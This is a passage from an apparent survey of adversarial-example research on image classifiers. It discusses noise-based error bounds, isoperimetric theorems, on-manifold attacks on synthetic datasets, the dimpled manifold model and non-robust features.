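If noise errors and adversarial examples have the same cause, training on noisy images might remove both. Ford and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks at several noise levels and tested each at the level it was trained on.

| Noise level σ | Accuracy on noisy training images | Accuracy on noisy test images |
|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 100% | 94.8% |
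| 0.075 | 100% | 90.4% |
| 0.15 | 99.9% | 77.5% |
| 0.25 | 99.4% | 62.2% |

At σ = 0.15, the network learned the noisy training images almost perfectly but got more than a fifth of the noisy test images wrong. Such errors affect many images rather than only a few difficult ones. For a network trained and tested at σ = 0.1, about 40% of test images had an error rate of at least one in a thousand under the noise. In a linear model, that rate would put an error within about 0.31 of each of those images.

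These results complicate the distribution-shift view. The training and test images in each row have the same kind of noise, so there is no distribution shift, and the remaining errors are ordinary test errors on a harder task. The phrase "test error in noise" in the paper's title fits this result better than "distribution shift" does.

The formula also helps explain why Goodfellow and colleagues found that training on noise gave digit classifiers almost no protection. Their noise was about as large per pixel as the attack, 0.25. A linear model that gets 1% of noisy images wrong at σ = 0.25 has its boundary about 0.58 away. But an attacker who changes all 784 pixels of a digit by 0.25 moves the image a Euclidean distance of 7, so a model would have to cope with far stronger noise to resist that attack. Ford and colleagues did find that training on strong noise gave moderate protection against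 small attacks, and that the relationship is less simple for other kinds of damage, such as fog and low contrast.

### What the isoperimetric inequality proves

So far the argument has relied on the boundary being nearly flat. Ford and colleagues also use a theorem that makes no assumption about the boundary. The oldest isoperimetric inequality says that, of all shapes on a flat surface with a given area, the circle has the shortest perimeter. The Gaussian version concerns sets that random noise hits with a given probability, and asks which of them has the fewest noisy points nearby. The answer is a half-space. If noise of strength σ lands in a set E with probability μ, then for any distance ε,

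P[a noisy image is within ε of E] ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(μ) + ε/σ).

When μ is below one half, the median distance from a noisy image to the nearest error is therefore at most −σΦ⁻¹(μ). This is the same expression as before, but here it is an upper limit for every possible model. With a 1% error rate at σ = 0.1, at least half of the noisy images are within 0.23 of an error, and at least 99.6% are within 0.5. An architecture or training method can raise this limit only by reducing the error rate under noise.

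Ford and colleagues tested how close real networks come to the limit by attacking 1,000 noisy copies of each test image. For all five networks, the distance from noisy images to the nearest errors was already near the maximum that the theorem allows for their error rates. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training increased this distance mainly by reducing the number of errors under noise.

However, the theorem bounds the distance from noisy images, whereas the standard experiments attack clean ones. Suppose a model is right about everything within 5.71 of a clean image and wrong about everything further away. At σ = 0.1, it gets about 1% of noisy copies wrong, and the typical noisy copy is only about 0.17 from an error, as the theorem requires. But the clean image is very robust, because its nearest error is 5.71 away. Conversely, a tiny pocket of errors right beside the clean image would make the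 model easy to attack, but random noise would almost never land in it. For clean images, then, the case depends on the finding that real boundaries are roughly flat, which the theorem cannot replace.

### Errors on a high-dimensional sphere

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) proved a related theorem that starts from errors on clean data, in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, usually cited as *Adversarial Spheres*. They generated random points on two spheres with the same centre and radii of 1 and 1.3, and trained networks to tell which sphere a point came from.

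In 500 dimensions, a network trained on 50 million points made no errors on 20 million test points. PGD still found errors, even when Gilmer and colleagues required every attacked point to stay on its own sphere. The average distance from a random point on the inner sphere to the nearest error they found was 0.18, while the two closest of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

The theorem says that if a model gets a share μ of the inner sphere wrong, the average distance from a random point to the nearest error is at most of order

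Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√n,

where n is the number of dimensions. For any fixed error rate, the distance therefore shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n. The proof uses an isoperimetric inequality for spheres, which says that errors are furthest from everything else, on average, when they form a single cap, the piece that a flat cut slices off. On an ordinary globe of radius 1, a cap with 1% of the surface begins at a height of 0.98 above the centre, right beside the pole. In many dimensions, nearly all of the surface is close to the equator, and a 1% cap begins at a height of about 2.33/√n. In 500 dimensions this is about 0.10, so even errors packed into one cap are close to nearly every point on the sphere.

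Making the model more accurate helps little. By the same approximation, reducing the error rate from 1% to one in ten million increases the greatest possible average distance only from about 0.10 to 0.23. Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 networks, with three designs and five training set sizes, and found that the distances were close to the theoretical maximum whenever they could measure the error rate.

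Adversarial examples are not inevitable on the spheres, though, because a model with no errors has none. A simple network suited to the task learned a perfect boundary when it had unlimited training data. With only a million training points, its estimated error rate was 10⁻²⁰, but it still had adversarial examples. Gilmer and colleagues also started this network from a perfect boundary and trained it as usual. Its average loss improved, but adversarial examples appeared within 1,000 steps. Ordinary training minimizes average loss, which errors this rare barely affect.

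The spheres support a slightly different claim from the noise experiments. The training and test points come from the same distribution, and the attacked points remain on the spheres, so these adversarial examples are ordinary in-distribution errors. The theorem would be a strong argument about photographs if photographs had similar geometry.

### Do natural images meet the assumptions?

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, proved similar results for a much wider range of data. They treat an image as a point in a cube, with one dimension for each pixel value. Take a class that the classifier assigns to no more than half of the cube, and let U be the highest density of that class anywhere, relative to images of pure random static. The classifier either gets a random image from the class wrong or gives a different label to some point within Euclidean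 distance ε, with probability at least

1 − U · exp(−2πε²) / (2πε).

The proof again relies on geometry. The other labels fill at least half of the cube, and in high dimensions any set that large is close to almost every point. Unlike the sphere theorem, this one does not require the model to make any errors. It also counts every change of label, including correct changes where the altered image really belongs to another class.

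The result depends heavily on U. If a class were spread evenly over the whole cube, U would be 1, and the theorem would guarantee that at least 93% of its images are misclassified or have an adversarial example within 0.5. But the guarantee at this distance disappears once the density anywhere exceeds about 15 times that of static. Natural images are far more concentrated than that. If each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image varied independently over only half of its range, U would be 2³⁰⁷², and the theorem would guarantee nothing for changes smaller than about 18. Real pixels are also strongly correlated with their neighbours, which makes the density even higher.

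Shafahi and colleagues recognise this way around their theorem and show that high dimensions alone do not make data harder to defend. They enlarged MNIST digits by replacing each pixel with a block of identical pixels, then proved that doubling an image's width doubles the Euclidean change needed to fool every possible classifier. The image's own Euclidean length also doubles, so the attacker gains nothing. But a CIFAR-10 classifier was far easier to fool than a classifier of enlarged digits with almost the same number of pixel values, with or without adversarial training. Shafahi and colleagues suspect that the limit on robustness is lower for more complex images. They call the question in their title "ill-posed" because the limit depends on the data, the attacker's strength and how we measure changes.

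### The shape of the error set

All these theorems face the objection that an error rate measures only the size of the error set, while the distance to the nearest error also depends on the set's shape. If water covers 1% of a country, most people live far from it when it forms one big lake, and close to it when it forms thousands of scattered ponds. Similarly, a classifier might have many errors in one remote region, or very few errors scattered near every image.

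The objection fails for Gaussian noise and for the sphere. By the isoperimetric inequalities, even the most favourable shape for the set of errors leaves errors close to most points, so a different shape can only bring them closer on average. Natural images follow neither distribution, and for them the objection is largely correct.

Gilmer and colleagues tested how error rate relates to the distance to the nearest error on MNIST by constructing two imaginary error sets, both half-spaces. The first cuts across the direction in which the digits vary most. It contains 1% of the images, and the average image is 6.59 away from it. The second cuts across a direction in which the digits hardly vary. It contains only 0.01% of the images, a hundredth as many, but the average distance to it is 0.084, nearly 80 times shorter. An ordinary network with an error rate of 0.7% had errors at an average distance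 of 1.3, far closer than its error rate requires. The adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues had twice the test error rate, 1.4%, but the nearest errors that attacks could find were about 5.0 away.

Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, developed a general method to search real image collections for an error set that contains a chosen share of the images and that an attacker can reach from as few others as possible. For CIFAR-10, with a 5% share and an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, they found a set reachable from only about 18% of the images, counting those already inside it. A classifier with exactly these errors would have about 82% robust accuracy. Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, searched among half-spaces and reduced the 18% to 6.3%, which raises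 the possible robust accuracy to 93.7%. The most robust of the real CIFAR-10 models described earlier reaches only about 75%.

Prescott and colleagues conclude that this kind of geometry is not an important reason why existing image classifiers are weak. Their result is strong evidence against applying the inevitability theorems to CIFAR-10, but it shows only that a favourable error set exists. Nobody knows how to train a classifier whose errors all fall inside it.

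*Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (Zhang and Evans, 2021) explains why training may never produce such errors. With two bell-shaped clusters of data, the best place for errors is the far side of one cluster, away from the other class. Those points are the easiest to classify, so no sensible classifier would get them wrong. Real classifiers make mistakes where the classes are hard to separate. Using labels from many people for each CIFAR-10 test image, Zhang and Evans found that leading models tend to make errors on images whose labels people disagree about. When they considered only error sets with similarly uncertain labels, the estimated limit on robust accuracy fell well below earlier estimates. The shape of the error set therefore strongly affects how robust a classifier can be, but training may rule out the most favourable shapes.

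This makes the noise argument more useful than the argument from clean test errors. On photographs, a low clean error rate leaves a wide range of possible distances to the nearest error. The error rate under noise around a particular image is much more informative about that distance, because the noise samples the region around the image, where the boundaries that Ford and colleagues examined were often roughly flat.

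### Later experiments

The closest later test appears at first to contradict Ford and colleagues. In *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023) trained separate networks to distinguish pairs of CIFAR-10 classes and found small attacks for about 90% of test images. They then applied 2,000 random changes to each of these images. When the changes were up to five times as large as the smallest attack they had found, the networks misclassified only 2.6% of the images even once. With changes up to ten times as large, that figure rose to 41%. On ImageNet, it was only 2.5% for ResNet50 and 1.4% for VGG19 at ten times the size, although attacks succeeded on more than 94% of images.

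In fact, a flat boundary predicts that such noise should usually fail. In the example with 3,072 dimensions, the noise had to move an image about 24 times as far as the nearest error to produce a 1% error rate. Sutton and colleagues prove that if the boundary is flat and at distance ε, a random change of size up to δ crosses it with probability at most

½(1 − ε²/δ²)^(n/2).

For CIFAR-10 images and changes ten times as large as the attack, this is about one in ten million. Two thousand tries should then succeed on at most about 0.02% of images, far below the observed 41%. The boundaries may curve around the images, or the attacks may have missed closer errors. A flat boundary would give roughly the observed result if the nearest errors were a third to two-fifths closer than those the attacks found.

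Sutton and colleagues also show that noise easily produces errors when typical data points lie right against the boundary. In high dimensions, random tests miss the errors when there is a small gap between the data and the boundary. If 2,000 noisy copies of an image produce no errors, we can be fairly confident only that the error rate is below about 0.15%. At σ = 0.1, a linear model with an error rate of 0.15% still has an error about 0.3 away from the image, well within the usual ℓ2 limit of 0.5. Errors under noise are therefore good evidence that adversarial examples are nearby, but finding no errors in a test of practical size is only weak evidence that there are none.

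The two papers disagree more clearly about training with noise. Sutton and colleagues found that even strong noise during training did not significantly reduce the success of attacks, and that it greatly reduced accuracy, whereas Ford and colleagues found a moderate benefit. Both papers used network designs from 2016 or earlier, so their results may not apply to vision transformers or the most robust recent models. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network already fit the linear formula worst, because its nearest errors were further away than the formula predicted from its noise errors. If stronger adversarial training widens that gap, noise errors will predict adversarial examples less well in the best models than they did in the networks of 2019.

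## Do adversarial examples lie outside the real data?

A network's errors under noise help predict the distance to its nearest adversarial example, but not whether a real image could ever occur there. According to Claim B, it could not, because attacked inputs lie where real data never, or almost never, fall. Researchers usually call this the off-manifold hypothesis. It would explain the failures simply. A network learns only from its training images, so training does little to control its answers off the data manifold, and an attacker who moves an image there may be able to get almost any answer.

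### Why photographs can't settle the question

To test whether adversarial examples lie off the manifold of real data, we need to know where that manifold is, and nobody knows this for photographs. Kindermans and Staats point out that lenses distort images in different ways and compression adds artifacts, so real photographs already contain many small irregularities.

These irregularities can be as large as an attack. Suppose a camera adds random noise with a standard deviation of two of the 255 brightness steps. This noise moves a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, a Euclidean distance of about 0.43, nearly as far as the usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5. The manifold is thick enough to contain many attacked images if we count noisy photographs as real data, but almost any change moves an image off it if we count only perfectly clean ones.

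Some researchers train a generative model on photographs and treat its outputs as the data manifold. But the model learns the manifold imperfectly, so a surprising result may be due to the generative model instead of the classifier. The clearest tests therefore use artificial images that researchers make by a process they fully control.

### Letters made by a known process

In *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018) built a dataset called FONTS. A program makes each 28-by-28-pixel image by picking a letter from A to J in one of 1,000 fonts, then shifting, shearing, scaling and rotating it at random. Six numbers describe the transformation. The letter, font and these six numbers determine each image, so the manifold of possible images is known exactly.

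Stutz and colleagues attacked a classifier of these letters with a version of PGD. For each attacked image x̃, they kept the letter and font fixed and searched for the transformation z whose image, dec(z), was closest to it. The distance to the manifold is then

min over z of ‖dec(z) − x̃‖₂,

which is zero if the program could have produced the attacked image. In nearly every case the closest image was the original one, so the distance to the manifold was about the same as the full length of the attacker's change. In other words, the attacks left the manifold almost at a right angle. Stutz and colleagues found the same on EMNIST, a large set of handwritten characters, where they had to estimate the manifold around each image from its 50 nearest neighbours.

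This confirms Claim B for FONTS, but a change in a random direction would also leave the manifold at almost a right angle. With the letter and font fixed, the manifold has only six dimensions, while the images have 784, so a random change would have only about 9% of its length along the manifold. Since random noise also takes these letters off the manifold, leaving it can't be enough to cause an error.

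### Errors that stay on the manifold

Stutz and colleagues also searched for adversarial examples that the program could have produced. They changed the six numbers instead of the pixels, using the classifier's gradient to find a transformation that would fool it. A large enough change of this kind could turn one letter into another, so they needed a definition that excludes real changes of class. If f is the classifier and y the original label, an altered image x̃ is an on-manifold adversarial example when

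f(x̃) ≠ y, but p(y | x̃) > p(y′ | x̃) for every other label y′.

The classifier misclassifies the image even though the original label is still the most probable under the true distribution. Stutz and colleagues point out that this condition excludes attacks that change the true label, such as the one in the toy example with 10,000 weak features.

On-manifold adversarial examples exist but are much harder to find than ordinary ones. Stutz and colleagues argue that they are generalization errors, the mistakes a model makes on new data from the training distribution. To test this, they trained classifiers on between 250 and 40,000 images. As the training set grew, both the test error and the success rate of on-manifold attacks fell, while the success rate of ordinary pixel attacks barely changed. Training with on-manifold adversarial examples also reduced the test error, especially when training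 images were scarce.

The argument is convincing about what kind of errors these are, but a low test error does not guarantee that they are hard to find. On the high-dimensional spheres that Gilmer and colleagues studied, an attack that stayed on the sphere found errors far too rare for any test set to reveal. The evidence is also weaker for more realistic images. Stutz and colleagues had to learn the manifold with generative models for EMNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CelebA (photographs of faces). The link between test error and on-manifold attacks was less clear on Fashion-MNIST, and most of the on-manifold face images were not very realistic.

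More data from the training distribution made the letter classifiers more accurate but no more robust to pixel attacks, so waiting for test error to fall is a poor defence against these attacks. We would expect this result if pixel attacks exploit regions that ordinary data never reach.

### Self-crossing curves and 66 million images

The letters did not show how a network would behave with nearly unlimited data. Kindermans and Staats tested this with Squiggles, a family of datasets in which each image shows a curve and the network must decide whether the curve crosses itself. In the main version, 1,200 numbers determine each curve. A program calculates 100 points along the curve, checks whether the line through them crosses itself, and draws the points as a grey image of 60 by 60 pixels. The labels are therefore always correct, and the program can produce as many images as needed.

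Kindermans and Staats trained a standard network, ResNet-34, on about 66 million images, roughly 55 times as many as ImageNet has, and showed it each image only once. It classified 98.75% of test images correctly. The task isn't trivial, because the same network reached only 89.35% when trained on about 33,000 images. The network trained on the larger set also remained accurate under an ordinary distribution shift, scoring 98.72% on curves from a different mathematical formula.

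A PGD attack on the pixels, with an ℓ2 budget of 0.15, reduced the network's accuracy from 98.75% to 12.86%, although the changes were very hard to see. Kindermans and Staats then attacked the 1,200 numbers behind each curve, so that every altered image was still a real squiggle, and recomputed the correct label after each change. They tried nine sizes of this on-manifold attack, and the most effective one reduced accuracy to 94.8%, a drop of about 4 points, compared with 86 for the pixel attack. Larger attacks did less damage because they often changed the correct label or made the curve easier to classify.

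The 94.8% is an upper limit, because a better search might find more errors. But the gap between the two attacks is too large for a moderately better search to close. This gap is strong evidence that, with enough data, most small-change adversarial examples for this task lie off the manifold.

### Which errors are excusable?

Kindermans and Staats also measured how difficult each image was by estimating how far its 1,200 numbers have to move before the correct answer changes. An image near this true class boundary might show a curve that only just crosses itself, which people also find hard to see. About 6% of all test images were within 0.01875 of the boundary, compared with 53% of the images that the network got wrong, so most of its ordinary errors were on objectively hard images.

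The errors from the on-manifold attack also tended to be nearer the boundary than a typical image, though not as near as the ordinary errors. The pixel attack, however, worked on both easy and hard images, and could make the network miss a large, obvious crossing. Mistakes like this make adversarial examples seem inexcusable to people.

### Training with noise and the off-manifold hypothesis

If adversarial examples succeed because they lie off the data manifold, thickening the manifold should stop them. To thicken it, Kindermans and Staats trained a network on squiggles with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.08 added to every pixel. The noise moved an image by about 4.8, or 32 times the attack budget of 0.15. Accuracy under the same pixel attack rose from 12.86% to 92.84%, and most of the remaining errors were on hard images near the true boundary. Kindermans and Staats conclude that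 the off-manifold hypothesis accounts for 92% of the successful attacks.

The experiment does not fully support that conclusion. In 3,600 dimensions, nearly all the noisy training images are at a distance of 4.6 to 5.0 from their clean originals, and almost none are within 0.15. The attacked images are therefore still unlike anything in the noisy training set.

The formula of Ford and colleagues suggests another explanation. If the boundary is flat, a network that misclassifies fewer than about 3% of an image's noisy copies at σ = 0.08 makes no errors within 0.15 of the clean image. Training on noise would then help by moving the network's boundary further from the clean image, whether or not the attacked images now lay on the manifold. Both explanations could be true, and we can't tell from the experiment which one accounts for the improvement.

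The experiment also shows a limit of the off-manifold hypothesis. PGD caused far more errors than random noise at the same distance from the clean image, even though the two kinds of altered image are equally likely under the noisy training distribution, as Kindermans and Staats note. Low probability therefore cannot explain the difference. The direction of the change also matters, and a full explanation must account for why some directions cause so many more errors than others.

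### Errors inside the training distribution

The main evidence against Claim B comes from *Adversarial examples within the training distribution* by Madan, Pfister and colleagues (2021). They used computer graphics to make about half a million images of objects in 11 categories, with the camera and lights placed at random within fixed ranges. Every object had the same plain material and background, so the images differed only in shape, viewpoint and lighting.

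Madan and colleagues took images that a network classified correctly and made small changes to the camera or the lights, staying within the ranges used in training. They used an evolutionary search, which tries many random variations, keeps the most promising ones and varies those again. This search doesn't need the gradient, and they argue that gradient attacks often miss on-manifold errors when there are only a few numbers to change. For a ResNet18 network, the search found errors for 71% of the correctly classified images by changing the camera and for 42% by changing the lights. The average change in the camera's settings was only 1.83% of their range.

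These errors are in-distribution, but they are only weak evidence against Claim B for the usual small-change attacks. Moving a camera slightly can change many pixels by a large amount, so the new image may be well outside the limits these attacks usually place on pixel changes. The networks also made many mistakes without any attack, as the table shows.

| Network | Accuracy on new images | Errors found by moving the camera | Errors found by changing the lights |
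|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-aliased network | 82% | 45% | 40% |
| Truly shift-invariant network | 80% | 53% | 25% |
| ResNet18, pretrained | 76% | 58% | 36% |
| ResNet18 | 75% | 71% | 42% |
| DeiT, distilled | 64% | 86% | 55% |
| DeiT | 63% | 85% | 51% |
| ViT | 58% | 85% | 65% |

An ordinary ResNet18 got a quarter of randomly chosen images wrong, which helps explain why a deliberate search found a mistake near most of the images it classified correctly. More accurate networks were generally harder to fool by moving the camera. This fits Stutz and colleagues' argument that on-manifold adversarial examples are generalization errors, and it suggests that attacks would succeed much less often against a network as accurate as the one trained on squiggles.

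Madan and colleagues also tested very accurate networks, but on much simpler data. They drew points at random from two separate high-dimensional cubes and trained networks to tell which cube each point came from. Until the training set reached a critical size, even networks with over 99% accuracy had in-distribution errors near almost every correctly classified point. The critical size was nearly 100 times larger in 100 dimensions than in 20, and in 500 dimensions even 10 million points were not enough. Adding 20,000 of the errors to a training set of 100,000 points made no difference.

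The errors formed a continuous region next to the class boundary. Madan and colleagues conclude that in-distribution errors arise because most high-dimensional data lie close to a true class boundary, which a network can easily misplace by a small amount. Their evidence comes mainly from the cubes. They could not make the same plots for rendered objects because nobody can say exactly where one object category ends and another begins.

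The results on cubes seem to conflict with those on squiggles, where on-manifold attacks mostly failed. One reason may be that points in a cube don't look like anything, so no change to them counts as imperceptible. Kindermans and Staats raise the same objection to the spheres. But the cube and squiggle studies both find that on-manifold errors tend to be near the true class boundary, and that a network needs enormous amounts of data to avoid them. For squiggles, 66 million examples may have been enough.

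### The dimpled manifold model

The off-manifold hypothesis describes where adversarial examples lie, but it doesn't explain why a network's decision boundary comes so close to real images. In *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021) propose an explanation based on how training shapes the boundary.

Shamir and colleagues picture the manifold as a flat horizontal sheet inside a cube, with images of cats and images of guacamole scattered across it. They argue that the decision boundary is usually closer to a second sheet lying almost on top of the first than to a vertical wall between the two groups. In the early "clinging" phase of training, the boundary moves towards the manifold. In the later "dimpling" phase, it bends slightly below the cats and slightly above the guacamole, so that each image ends up on the correct side.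 These shallow dimples are easier to learn than a wall that winds between thousands of images.

The dimpled manifold model explains several odd facts about adversarial examples. A picture of a cat is far from any real picture of guacamole, but a short step off the image manifold takes it across the decision boundary into a vast region of images that the network classifies as guacamole, though they look nothing like it. The step is perpendicular to the manifold, so the change looks like noise rather than guacamole. Adversarial training makes the dimples in the boundary deeper, which forces the boundary to bend more sharply and may reduce accuracy on clean images.

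Shamir and colleagues observed this in networks with two or three inputs. For real images, they estimated the manifold with an autoencoder, a network that compresses each image to a short list of numbers and reconstructs it. They measured how perpendicular an attack was by dividing its full length by the length of the part that runs along the manifold. They also measured how much further an attack had to go when confined to the manifold.

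| Dataset | Dimensions of image / manifold | Length ratio, random change | Length ratio, attack | Distance of on-manifold attack, relative to ordinary attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 / 16 | 7.0 | 3.7 | 3.6 times |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 / 128 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 6.2 times |
| ImageNet | 150,528 / 3,584 | 6.5 | 5.5 | 5.7 times |

The measurements are about what we would expect if the network were no more sensitive to changes off the manifold than to changes along it, whereas the dimpled manifold model predicts that training creates unusually steep gradients off the manifold. The attacks are nearly perpendicular to the manifold, but random changes are about as perpendicular, and on MNIST and ImageNet they are more so. On-manifold attacks have to go several times further, but a similar increase occurs in a linear model whose weights point in a random direction. Confining an attack on such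 a model to k of n dimensions makes it √(n/k) times longer on average, which is roughly the ratio in the "random change" column.

The estimates of the manifold are also rough. Shamir and colleagues report that the autoencoder's copy of a CIFAR-10 image was on average 7.88 away from the original, while an ordinary attack needed to move the image only about 0.3. The directions they treated as lying along the manifold may therefore be inaccurate at the scale of an attack. Shamir and colleagues also leave open why an attack on one network often fools another. Their model does not require two networks to bend their boundaries in the same way, though the researchers hope the shared shape of the manifold will explain why attacks transfer.

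Melamed and other colleagues later analyzed part of this picture mathematically in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (2023). They proved that when the training data lie in a flat subspace, a simple network can keep large gradients at right angles to it. Under certain conditions, moving along a single direction off the subspace can flip the label of any data point. This happens because each training step changes a neuron's weights only along directions that the data contain, so the weights in all other directions keep their random starting values. The network therefore remains sensitive to changes in those directions. They also showed that smaller starting weights, or a penalty on large weights, make the network more robust to such changes.

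This gives the off-manifold hypothesis a precise mechanism, but it differs from the dimpled manifold model because the sensitivity is left over from before training instead of developing during it. The theorem about flipping labels applies only when the number of directions missing from the data is at least 32(m − 1)log(m²d), where m is the number of neurons and d is the number of input values. For images the size of CIFAR-10's, this limits the network to about eight neurons.

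### How much of this applies to photographs?

Tests on photographs have to approximate the manifold, and their results depend heavily on the approximation. Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2022) tried two approximations in *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples*. In one, they changed the internal settings of an image generator instead of the pixels. This reduced an ordinary CIFAR-10 network's accuracy from 91.80% to 3.41%, slightly lower than its 5.39% under a pixel attack. An adversarially trained network kept 50.18% accuracy under the pixel attack but only 8.51% under the generator attack.

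Xiao and colleagues conclude that on-manifold adversarial examples are powerful and that researchers have neglected them. However, they limited changes to the generator's settings rather than to the pixels, and they acknowledge that the resulting images may be far from the originals. The generator may also produce images that are unrealistic or no longer clearly belong to their class. Kindermans and Staats could recompute the correct label after every change to a squiggle, but nobody can do this for generated photographs.

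The other approximation did limit the size of the change. Xiao and colleagues compared an attack restricted to the 500 directions in which CIFAR-10 images of a given class vary most with one restricted to the 500 in which they vary least. An ordinary network had 12% accuracy under the first attack and 22% under the second. Attacks can therefore succeed without using the directions in which images hardly vary. But this doesn't show that the altered images were realistic, because a flat space of 500 dimensions contains many more images than a thin, curved manifold inside it.

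More recent work uses better generators. *NatADiff* (2025) uses a diffusion model, which turns noise into a picture in many small steps, to make pictures of ImageNet classes that fool a classifier. For 12 pairs of classes, the pictures formed clusters between real images of the correct class and real images of the wrong one. This resembles the result on squiggles, where on-manifold errors tended to be near the true boundary, but it is weaker evidence because the method steers the generator towards places where two classes meet.

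Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, instead measured how much of the space of possible images a network assigns to each class. They started from random static and followed the network's gradient until it was at least 90% confident that the image showed, say, a cat. They repeated this many times and estimated how many dimensions the resulting images spread over. One of their two measures is the participation ratio,

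(λ₁ + λ₂ + … )² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + … ),

where each λ is the variance of the images in one independent direction. The ratio is 1 if all the variation is in a single direction, and equals the full number of dimensions if every direction varies equally.

The images that an ordinary CIFAR-10 network confidently assigned to a class formed a region with about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible dimensions. Real photographs of a class spread over about 10 dimensions by the same measure and about 20 by another. Salvatore and colleagues argue that each class region therefore fills so much of the space that any image is close to every class region. Across 18 networks, the more robust ones had class regions with fewer dimensions, down to about 250 for the most robust. Most of the images in these regions still looked like static, but for a few classes in the most robust networks they became recognisable dogs, horses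 and deer.

These results fit the idea that networks give confident answers across huge regions that contain no photographs. But the comparison with people is less fair than it seems. Salvatore and colleagues compare every image a network accepts as a cat with photographs of real cats, but people would also accept a cat photograph with static added, and such images vary in all 3,072 dimensions. The search also starts from static and stops as soon as the network is confident, so some of the measured spread may come from the starting images. The link between large class regions and failures across 18 networks doesn't show that one causes the other, since adversarial training could change both.

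If clean photographs have only about 20 dimensions, Claim B is probably true of ordinary attacks on them. A random change to a CIFAR-10 image would have only about 8% of its length along 20 given directions, so an attack would have to be very unusual to stay on the manifold. But the same reasoning applies to harmless noise, so distance from the manifold can't explain why a network fails on one image and not on another that is equally far from it.

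Noise training is also unlikely to work as well on other data as it did on squiggles. Kindermans and Staats repeated the experiment with images of 120 by 120 pixels. Clean accuracy rose to 99.59%, and the best on-manifold attack reduced it only to 98.62%, but pixel attacks on the ordinary network became more effective. The network trained with noise kept 96.50% accuracy at the old ℓ2 budget of 0.15. But the larger images have four times as many pixels, so the budget must double to allow the same change per pixel. At 0.30, accuracy was 88.52%, compared with 92.84% for the smaller images.

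Ford and colleagues had already found that training with noise worked much less well on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Kindermans and Staats blame the shortage of data and the unclear labels. An ImageNet photograph can show both a dog and a pile of cherries, for example, but only one label counts as correct. They expect that with a larger, cleaner ImageNet, networks would still have adversarial examples, though training with noise would be a somewhat better defence.

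## Do adversarial examples come from real patterns in the data or from flaws in the model?

Distance from the data manifold can't explain why some directions of change are much more harmful than others. Ilyas et al. (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that the harmful directions correspond to real patterns in the data. Training rewards only accuracy, so a classifier learns to rely on any pattern that helps predict the label, including patterns too faint for people to see. An attacker can reverse a faint pattern with a small change. The "bugs" in the title are flaws in a particular model, such as overfitting, that don't reflect real differences between images.

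### Useful, robust and non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled so that it has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 over the data. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label, so that

E[y · f(x)] > 0.

A useful feature is robust if it still tends to agree with the label after an attacker has done the worst that the budget allows:

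E[ min over allowed δ of y · f(x + δ) ] > 0.

A useful feature is non-robust if an attack makes this second average negative, so that the feature now points to the wrong class.

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues give a toy example with both robust and non-robust features, in which a classifier can use one strong feature or 10,000 weak ones. The strong feature has a usefulness of 0.90, which an attack of size 0.06 reduces only to 0.84. The scaled average of the weak features has a usefulness of 0.95, so training for accuracy alone favours it, but the same attack reduces its usefulness to −0.95.

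Ilyas and colleagues also analysed two bell-shaped clusters of data, one for each class. Suppose one measurement averages +1 or −1, depending on the class, with a standard deviation of 1. A second, independent measurement averages +0.1 or −0.1 with a standard deviation of 0.05. The most accurate classifier weights each measurement by its mean divided by its variance, which gives weights of 1 and 40. It gets 98.7% of points right, but its boundary is only about 0.12 from the centre of each cluster, because an attacker can easily change the measurement with the large weight. For small ℓ2 budgets, adversarial training in effect replaces each variance σ² with

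σ²/2 + 1/λ + √(σ²/λ + σ⁴/4),

where λ gets smaller as the budget grows. If 1/λ is 0.1, the two weights become nearly equal, at 0.84 and 0.85. The boundary moves out to about 0.77 from each centre, and accuracy falls to 86%. Adversarial training therefore makes the classifier treat the small-scale measurement as much noisier than it really is.

This theory has the same weakness as the earlier toy example, because a successful attack on the best possible classifier arguably changes the true label. The argument about photographs therefore depends on experiments.

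### Learning from wrong labels

In the best-known experiment, Ilyas and colleagues trained a network on images that all seem to have the wrong label. They first trained an ordinary network on CIFAR-10. For each training image, they chose a target class, used PGD with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 to change the image until the network assigned it to that class, and relabeled it as that class. A picture that still looks like a cat might now be labeled "deer". They then trained a new network from scratch on the altered images and tested it on unaltered, correctly labeled images.

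In one version of the experiment, they chose each target at random. In the other, the target was always the next class on the list, so every cat became a "deer". They repeated both versions on Restricted ImageNet, which groups some of ImageNet's classes into nine broad ones, such as dogs and fish.

| Training images | Accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images | Accuracy on ordinary Restricted ImageNet images |
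|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Attacked images, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Attacked images, next class as target | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. The next-class result is especially surprising because a network that learned from what people can see would label every cat a deer and get nearly every test image wrong. The new network could do well only by learning from the attacker's tiny changes. If those changes had merely exploited a quirk of the first network, learning them would not have helped the new network recognise real deer.

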